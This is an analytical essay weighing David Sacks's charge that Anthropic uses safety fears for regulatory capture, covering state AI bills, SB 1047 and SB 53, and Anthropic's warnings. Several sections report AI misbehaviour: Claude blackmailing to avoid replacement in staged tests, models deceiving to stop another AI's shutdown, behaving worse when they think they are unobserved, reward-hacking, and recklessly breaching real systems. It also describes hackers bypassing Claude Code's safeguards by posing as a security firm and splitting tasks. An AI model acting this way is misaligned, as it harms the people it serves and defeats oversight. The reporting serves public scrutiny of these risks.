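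An exemption also protects startups only from direct costs. Many startups build on larger companies' models, so a rule could still hurt them by making those models more expensive or preventing their release. An extra $1 million in costs would barely affect the prices of a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a rule that kept a model off the market could do far more damage to the startups that rely on it.

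Regulation can favour large firms over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argued that rules can have these effects on competition even when they do more good than harm overall. Someone who shows that a safety rule favours large companies has therefore found a drawback, but still has to weigh it against the rule's benefits.

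Amodei and Sacks argued about this again in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the capture charge on *All-In*. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks said Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while helping smaller ones. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He accepted that big restaurant chains can probably follow food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison shows that such rules can coexist with much competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, which has only a handful of competitors.

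### Capture among the large companies

A revenue exemption doesn't help rivals above the threshold, including Anthropic's most direct competitors. A large company could gain an advantage over them by getting its existing practices written into law. Suppose two companies each have $50 billion in annual revenue, and the first already spends $100 million a year on safety testing while the second spends nothing. If a law requires both to test at the first company's level, the first company's costs stay the same and the second's rise by $100 million a year, which is only 0.2% of its revenue. The law would hurt the second company more if the tests also delayed its new models by several months.

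A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, so that they avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have "to be operating at that level". Anthropic's comment about SB 53 formalising existing practices fits this description, but the more companies already followed those practices, the smaller Anthropic's advantage would be.

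Anthropic wanted safety work to be a legal duty so that competition would not erode it. Companies could then no longer save money by skipping the work, an effect a critic would call raising rivals' costs. Whether that effect is a benefit or a harm depends on whether the safety work is worth its cost.

In a similar case that Carpenter and Moss discuss, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust in factories once they had complied with them. He concluded that the firms now valued the rule because the cost of complying would keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss thought he drew this conclusion too quickly, since inertia or broad public support for the limits could also explain why the rule was stable. The details of what Anthropic asked for would be more revealing. If it pushed for a requirement that matched its own methods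 when an equally protective one would have been cheaper for its rivals, that would be good evidence of capture.

### How AI companies influence policy

In the most directly relevant study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before SB 53 or the moratorium existed. Most worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, with a few in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence, asked what was missing, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time.

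| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
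| Status | Using technical reputation or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Fewer experts named donations and gifts (four interviews), and procedural obstruction and flooding officials with information were each mentioned by only one. These figures show how many experts thought a channel was important and don't measure how much influence anybody had.

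Agenda-setting is also the channel that best fits Sacks's complaint. One example in the study is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing the risks of more capable models. Some experts worried that such documents effectively set the agenda for regulation, because legislators start from what companies have already written. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and self-regulation can often be beneficial.

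But most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, which is the opposite of what Sacks describes. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out, so regulatory barriers were irrelevant. The other said AI companies weren't trying to build such barriers because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. That second reason no longer holds, because Anthropic now has a very large business to protect. Its annual revenue run rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

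Later research also focuses on companies resisting rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use technical measures for privacy, fairness and safety to influence the law and resist oversight. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument for industry's position, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

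Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their categories are also broad enough to include breaking copyright or privacy law. The two people who read each article picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from three periods ending in March 2025, so the sample offers little evidence about this dispute.

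*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, notes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage rather than trying to create new barriers. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter say the old picture of powerful firms buying barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality. These accounts of how firms usually behave make Sacks's theory less likely at the outset. But Anthropic was unusual among AI companies in publicly supporting SB 53, so they are only a rough guide to what it was doing.

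### The charge in a strong and a weak form

Critics of Anthropic make the charge in two forms. In the strong form, Anthropic intends to hurt its rivals. In the weak form, the effect is the same whatever Anthropic intends. (This is a different distinction from the one Carpenter and Moss draw between strong and weak capture, which is about how much harm a captured rule does.) The strong form requires all four of these premises, and the weak form only the first three:

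1. **Anthropic changed what lawmakers enacted.** Amendments that matched its requests would support this, as would legislators saying that its endorsement won votes. Evidence that a bill would have passed in the same form anyway would count against it.
2. **The resulting rules are bad for the public.** This would be true if they cost more than any plausible reduction in risk was worth. It would be false if the rules prevented serious harm cheaply, which depends partly on whether Anthropic's warnings are right.
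3. **The rules give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.** Startups closing or struggling to raise money because of the rules would support this. Trivial compliance costs, or costs that fell most heavily on Anthropic, would count against it.
4. **Anthropic wanted the rules for that reason.** Internal documents would be the best evidence. A habit of supporting only the rules that cost it little, while opposing equally useful ones that cost it more, would also be suspicious. Support for rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would point the other way.

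The second premise is especially hard to test. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests that one way to identify the public interest is to look at what elected legislators wrote into law, then ask whether industry has pulled policy away from it. That test works when an agency fails to enforce a statute, but not for SB 53, because Sacks's complaint is about the statute itself. Neither the legislature's vote for the bill nor Anthropic's support for it shows whether he is right.

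Anthropic's rapid growth is poor evidence for the third premise, since demand for its coding tools explains much of that growth. Amodei's support for startup exemptions is limited evidence against the fourth, because Anthropic's most serious competitors are other very large companies, and it gives up little by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue. Clark has also publicly opposed giving industry too much control over the rules. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) warn that relying too heavily on companies for technical standards leaves decisions about values to private actors who are not democratically accountable. It would be odd for someone secretly trying to write his competitors' rules to publish this, though an article can't prove what a company wants in private.

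The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for the weak form. It says many AI safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators, but that the rules they support still tend to burden smaller firms. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require proof of Amodei's motives. It is also more a criticism of particular laws than of Anthropic, and it fails for any law whose exemptions protect small companies. Wei and colleagues would count the weak form as capture if the first three premises were true, but Carpenter and Moss would not, since they require intent.

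Sacks made the strong form of the charge when he called Anthropic's behaviour a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", because a strategy is deliberate. But a strategy can fail, so his first sentence could be true even if Anthropic had never captured anything. Capture usually describes an agency or legislature that has already yielded, and advocacy alone is at most an attempt at it.

In October 2025 Anthropic had little to capture in Washington, because Congress had passed no frontier AI law and the White House was openly hostile to the company's position. California is a better candidate, since Carpenter and Moss accept that an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. There are precedents at state level. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that technology companies successfully lobbied in the early 2020s for privacy laws they approved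 of. In his second sentence, Sacks alleges more than an attempt at capture, because he says that state laws are already damaging startups.

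## Whether Anthropic's warnings are fearmongering

Fearmongering means spreading alarm that the evidence does not warrant, usually to gain something by it. The danger may not exist, or it may be real but described as bigger, nearer or more certain than the evidence allows. People sometimes also use the word for a justified warning that benefits the person giving it. For example, a company that makes smoke alarms gains from warning people about house fires, which are a real danger. The company's interest is a good reason to check the warning, but the warning isn't fearmongering if the evidence supports it.

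Most of Anthropic's warnings are about what AI may do in the future, so nobody can yet show whether they are true. It is easier to check whether Anthropic described its evidence accurately and whether people with no stake in the company interpret it the same way.

### Evidence and metaphor in Clark's essay

Clark's essay, which provoked Sacks's post, mixes reports of evidence with metaphors and predictions, sometimes in the same paragraph.

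| What Clark wrote | Kind of statement | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| A boat-racing program kept setting itself on fire because that scored more than finishing | Report of an experiment | Clark and Amodei published it in 2016 with a recording |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acts as if it knows it is a tool | Report of test results | Anthropic published the results with the model |
| AI adds "non-trivial chunks of code" to the systems that train its successors | Report from inside the industry | Outsiders could not easily check it in 2025 |
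| Such a system will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed | Prediction | An argument, but no evidence |
| "I am sure it is coming to life" | Metaphor | None, and Clark's argument does not need it |

Clark describes AI as a creature, but his underlying argument is that companies are building systems whose behaviour they cannot fully explain or predict, and that some of this behaviour is already strange. His fear does not depend on AI being self-aware.

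That argument is reasonable. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why the Sonnet 4.5 result matters. The model could sometimes tell that it was in a safety test. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. Safety tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is. The finding is specific and fairly unsettling, but Clark conveyed his concern to readers through the image of a pile of clothes that begins to move.

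Clark also overstates some of his evidence. After describing the boat, he says that a language model rewarded for seeming helpful is no different. Amodei contradicts him in his essay, writing that researchers have not found AI models to be single-mindedly focused on one narrow goal, as some theories of AI risk assume, because the models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. The boat program had only a score to maximise. No evidence supports Clark's statement that people are "guaranteed to lose" if they don't believe in the creature. He is more careful elsewhere, saying that he is optimistic about getting AI to work for people and that success isn't certain.

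In the same essay, Amodei complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had used "language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and provoked a backlash. His co-founder's description of AI as a mysterious creature out of a fairytale comes close to that kind of language, though Amodei was not referring to it.

It is less clear that such language frightens people. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read a packet of articles. Some packets described AI in humanlike terms, such as "how they think", and others had the same content without those terms. On nearly every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI, the wording made little or no difference to how people's views changed. However, the humanlike terms were much milder than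 Clark's, and a single reading session can't show how years of hearing AI called a creature might affect people.

Clark's demands were modest compared with his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to disclose information about jobs and about AI with the wrong goals, and to monitor their platforms for harm to children and to mental health. He thought all this should be in place before the crisis he expected. Someone trying to scare competitors out of the market would probably have asked for more. The demands could still have suited Anthropic, since monitoring for harm to mental health would have been a bigger job for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had far more ordinary users in 2025 than Claude.

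The essay's factual claims hold up fairly well, then, and its exaggeration is mostly in the imagery and in a few statements of certainty.

### Whether Anthropic believes its own warnings

Clark's defenders, including some critics of AI safety groups, argued that nobody would publish such an essay without believing it. The essay is clumsy as lobbying. A professional lobbyist would have cut most of the passages where Clark says he is "deeply afraid", retells a relative's nightmare about a robot car, and gives his opponents a line to use against him about a crisis giving policymakers "air cover".

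Stronger evidence of sincerity comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and who resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, quoted him as saying that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he wrote that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway. His accusation of recklessness makes sense only if the people he accuses believe in the danger.

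Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". If he were right, Coxon's testimony would be worth very little. But it would be odd for Anthropic to arrange for a former employee to publicly accuse it of recklessness two months before it sold shares to the public.

Sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest. People easily believe that their own work is very important, especially when they are well paid for it.

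The technology writer Jeffrey Emanuel replied to Clark's defenders that sincerity does not matter if the warnings slow the country down. Sacks made a similar argument in January 2026, when he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race and cited Stanford research on how optimism about AI varies between countries, as Fortune (2026) reported. Emanuel is right that sincere people can do a lot of harm. But a true warning can also slow a country down, and if the danger is serious enough, slowing down is sensible. Emanuel therefore also needs evidence that the warnings are wrong, or that slowing down would do more harm than the reduction in risk would do good.

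### Why Anthropic keeps building

Rabois had argued that a company that believed its own rhetoric would shut down and then lobby. Anthropic's standard answer, which long predates this dispute, is that powerful AI is probably coming regardless of what Anthropic does. It would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety, and it calls this "a calculated bet".

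The journalist Derek Thompson pressed Clark on the same problem in March 2026. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, pointed out that the United States does not let private companies build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said Anthropic had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for knowledge of nuclear technology and keep dangerous information from spreading. This is a sensible answer about which uses of AI to allow, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be building the technology.

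Anthropic's bet succeeds only if its presence reduces the danger from AI by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Rivals would probably carry on without Anthropic, but its success gives them a reason to hurry. The argument that somebody else will probably build the models anyway could also justify continuing however dangerous they become.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. That November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the decision to drop the commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

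Dropping the commitments is consistent with the view that one company achieves little by stopping alone. It also strengthens Rabois's charge, because the commitments were the clearest sign that Anthropic would give up money for safety if its warnings came true, and the company withdrew them while its business was growing rapidly. Thompson reported that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026.

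Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down slightly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

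If that estimate is about right, the delay gives the world almost no extra time, though six more weeks of security work could still be useful. The delay is modestly good evidence of sincerity, because a newly listed company gives something up by waiting. It also shows that Rabois offered a false choice, since a company can slow down without closing. But it doesn't fit well with what Anthropic did in February. If it makes no sense for one company to promise a pause on its own, it's hard to see what one company gains by pausing for six weeks.

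### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

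Anthropic followed this with a larger study of 16 models from several developers. This time Claude controlled the email system of an invented firm, Summit Bridge, and found a plan to shut the model down. In up to 96% of runs, Claude threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair, according to *‘Maybe me too’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Sacks attacked the study on television in April 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had "to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get their headline, and had set up a situation where blackmail was the only logical result. He argued that the AI was following instructions rather than scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour in real-world use.

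Much of this criticism is fair. If the researchers rewrote the scenario until it produced blackmail, the 96% figure describes one carefully chosen situation and doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic had already admitted most of this. Its 2025 write-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, said that the researchers had deliberately closed off other options and knew of no such cases in real use, but the headlines left this out.

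Sacks's claim that the AI was only following instructions is weaker. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and in the same write-up Anthropic reported that explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Researchers outside Anthropic have had similar results. Rogelberg described a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, also staged, in which all seven models tested acted deceptively to prevent the shutdown of another AI system.

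In his essay, Amodei answers the complaint about artificial set-ups by arguing that real training may contain similar traps that nobody planned and that developers recognise only afterwards. In one example, from training environments that Anthropic really uses, researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. This is better evidence than the blackmail test, because nobody wrote a story that led up to the bad behaviour.

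In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had fixed the blackmail problem. The company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, and retrained Claude on stories about AI characters that behave well and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero for blackmail on the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the original dilemmas as fictional and the models' actions in them as "egregiously misaligned".

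The explanation partly supports Sacks, since it suggests that Claude was acting out a familiar story. But as The Next Web pointed out, the damage is the same even if an AI system is only playing the part of an evil AI. The zero scores are encouraging, though a model that recognises a famous test could pass it without being safe elsewhere. Announcing the scores also counts a little against the charge of fearmongering, because a company that wanted people to stay frightened of blackmail would have little reason to announce a fix.

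Sacks's point about the wild was accurate enough in April, but later events weakened it. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The independent evaluator METR investigated OpenAI's case, CNN reported Meta's and The Indian Express reported Google's. Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. None of this was blackmail, and human mistakes contributed a lot. But the models broke into real systems and went too far in pursuit of a goal, which is close to what the staged experiments were meant to warn about.

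### The espionage report

In November 2025, a month after Sacks's post, Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the hackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, though the hackers succeeded against only a few targets.

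Senator Chris Murphy responded by demanding that Congress make AI regulation a priority. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said they were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Meta was a leading publisher of open-weight models, so LeCun, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest. But he had been sceptical of AI doom for years, and a commercial interest doesn't refute either his argument or Anthropic's report.

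LeCun did not say what was wrong with the report. Security researchers complained more specifically that Anthropic had left out technical details, such as network addresses and samples of the attack code, that would have let others check its account. The figure of 80 to 90% is Anthropic's own estimate from records that only it could see. Anthropic also mistakenly exaggerated the threat by writing that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, which it soon corrected to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

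Anthropic included facts that made the attack look less impressive. Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully automated attacks. The attack also embarrassed the company, because the hackers had got past Claude's safeguards. It is a poor argument for suppressing open-weight models, since the hackers used a closed one. The attack very probably happened roughly as Anthropic described, but outsiders had to take the most alarming number on trust.

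### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its most dramatic warning about a product in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was too good at hacking. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Google and Apple (Small, 2026), so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some more than twenty years old. According to The Hill, its researchers wrote, "This time, the threat is not hypothetical." The company also briefed senior US officials on what the model could do.

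Critics called this a marketing ploy, and Small listed Sacks among those who accuse Anthropic of using safety warnings for regulatory capture. The critics had a good precedent in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that was weak by later standards. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark then worked, withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

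Mythos was much more capable than that. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, assessed finding software flaws separately from exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but it was unclear how much practical gain Mythos offered in finding them. Anthropic's most quoted claim, that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, was therefore about the ability where its advance was harder to establish.

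Other observers also thought the advance was real. In *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Albergotti (2026) saw a step up in capability in both Mythos and a rival OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the advance for publicity. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, was more alarmed, and wrote in *Former national cyber director* (Walden, 2026) that Mythos could hack nearly anything and that the country wasn't ready. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, heard from people in the industry that the tool was good and useful but "not magical", and placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. In July a security expert still called the warnings pure hype, according to *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026).

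Some of the most extreme claims came from outside the company. Small reported that the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy had warned that Mythos could enable biological and chemical weapons and "novel weapons we can't even envision", but the evidence Anthropic had publicised was about software.

The warning was also useful to Anthropic because it advertised the model's power and supported the company's image as the responsible AI developer. The think tank Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that Mythos turned a long-predicted risk into a real one, but cautions that the response could concentrate control over AI in a few hands, which can happen even when a warning is justified.

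However, if the talk of danger was purely a sales strategy, it backfired by persuading the government that these models were dangerous enough to restrict. In June, Anthropic released an updated Mythos to vetted customers and a more guarded version, Fable 5, to everyone else. Within days, the Trump administration put export controls on both, after Amazon told officials that someone had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access. The government lifted the controls around the end of the month, once Anthropic had added more protections.

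### Sacks on evidence and panic

Sacks at least partly accepted the warning about Mythos. In an interview that June, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described the model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and agreed that some frontier models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. He also called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly requires government intervention but has "very little evidence to support it". He said he was open to evidence but feared a "knee-jerk" response.

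These statements are compatible if he meant that hacking is a proven danger and human extinction isn't. Even so, once he granted that Anthropic was right about a cyber weapon, he could no longer dismiss its warnings as a group and would have to judge each one separately.

Sacks's case is strongest on jobs, where Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has publicly disagreed with Amodei. Besides predicting the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 20%, perhaps within five years. Clark told Thompson he disagreed because society could choose the outcome, and added that big changes in employment take a long time to work through the economy. As evidence against the warning, Sacks cited the 172,000 jobs the US economy added in May 2026 and credited AI with much of the growth, but a single month's total isn't enough to test a five-year forecast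 about junior office workers.

Amodei's language has become more urgent. In his essay in early 2026, he wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and that drastic action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone then had. By September he was calling for a slowdown and warning that the internet could fall to swarms of rogue AI agents in "as little as six months", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Mythos and the summer's break-ins came between the two statements, so he had reasons to be more worried. But "could" and "as little as" make the forecast almost impossible to refute, because if it hasn't happened by March 2027, he can say that he never called it likely.

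Sacks responded to this new wave of warnings in his mid-September interview with CBS News, describing a growing panic. He suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown, and thought developers were responsible for making their technology safe. Rozen reported that at a Politico event on 16 September, Sacks blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for the public's concern and spoke of a "fear-mongering playbook". Sacks said new regulation was unnecessary because developers would be liable if something went wrong.

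Sacks is probably right that alarming coverage affects opinion. In one part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their fear of losing control of AI did not clearly change. This part of the experiment had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, so that result is less reliable than the one about AI's effect on society. Accurate articles could shift opinion as much as misleading ones, so the experiment can't show that the public's concern is a panic.

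Amodei made the opposite accusation the same week, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. False reassurance deserves as much scrutiny as false alarms, and AI companies have an obvious motive for it, since most of them would rather customers and regulators didn't worry about their products.

### Warnings from people with no stake in Anthropic

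The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than Anthropic. Computing pioneer Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) treated the September warnings as the revival of a long-running debate.

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised Anthropic and has argued for years that companies oversell their AI, also wants outside rules. He told PBS News in September 2026 that self-regulation was "not enough" (*Self-regulation 'not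 enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that the danger is real. They read the same papers and influence one another, and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks they are wrong. But Bengio's warnings are very hard to explain as part of Anthropic's commercial strategy. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges Anthropic's most important employees to quit.

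## Whether Anthropic is behind the wave of state AI laws

State legislatures were considering many AI bills when Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy". *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 136 had become law by late November. Its totals for 2024 were 635 bills and 99 laws. But very few of these bills dealt with the dangers Anthropic warns about.

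### What the states passed

Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI bill, so their totals differ. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 159 laws in 46 states. Gluck, Do and Rice (*The State of State AI*, 2025) analysed two lists of bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The longer list, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, has 1,033 bills from 2025, and about 70% of them would have put no obligation on industry. Many dealt with how schools and government agencies use AI.

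The shorter list has 210 bills, which the forum chose because they affect companies directly or indirectly. These are some of its larger categories, along with the ones closest to Anthropic's concerns:

| Subject | Share of the forum's list |
|---|---|
| Government's own use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated decisions with serious effects on people | 11.7% |
| Generative AI, such as labels on AI-made content | 10.9% |
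| Hiring and the workplace | 9.6% |
| Health care | 8.8% |
| AI safety, including testing and whistleblowers | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if every bill in the "AI safety" category was about frontier models, the two categories together would make up only about 8% of the list. The list has no category for deepfakes, but they were the main subject of the AI laws that states had signed by August 2025, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. Deepfakes remained a common subject the next year, when the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, counted 188 deepfake bills in 38 states by March.

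The bills that passed are better evidence than those only introduced. By September 2025, 20 bills from the forum's list that directly affected industry had passed both chambers of a legislature. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were about frontier models. Governors had already signed 11 of the others, on subjects such as mental health chatbots and doctors' use of AI, and six of those 11 had Republican lead sponsors, in Arkansas, Montana, Texas and Utah. Anthropic has no obvious connection to a Texas law on AI in medical diagnosis, for example.

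The pattern continued in 2026. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025. The most common subject was companion chatbots, which are programs that people talk to as if to a friend or partner. States passed 14 laws on them, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Only Illinois passed a full bill on frontier safety, while Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protections.

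Sacks was wrong if he meant the whole wave of state AI laws, because only two of the 159 that Brennen counted for 2025 were frontier laws. His claim is more plausible for the frontier laws alone, since Anthropic was clearly involved in at least one of them.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or helped write it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* does not list Anthropic among the bill's three co-sponsors, which were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group.

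The bill was much tougher than SB 53. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

In July 2024 Anthropic told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters they caused rather than tell them in advance how to prevent them. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between Anthropic's version and the original. He wrote that Anthropic now believed the bill's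 "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

Gizmodo later wrote that Anthropic had opposed the 2024 bill, SB 1047. That overstates its position, but Anthropic did spend that summer making the strictest AI safety bill in the country milder. This needs explaining if Anthropic wants harsh rules to burden its rivals. One possible explanation is that SB 1047 would have burdened Anthropic too, and that the company prefers rules that burden it little.

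Other companies were more hostile to the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that OpenAI said AI regulation should be left to the federal government. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called*, described an intense lobbying campaign to defeat the bill. The legislature still passed it with broad support, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

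Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. But he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the next bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces his message. Newsom was therefore open to a state law on frontier AI a year before Anthropic endorsed one.

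### SB 53, the bill that passed

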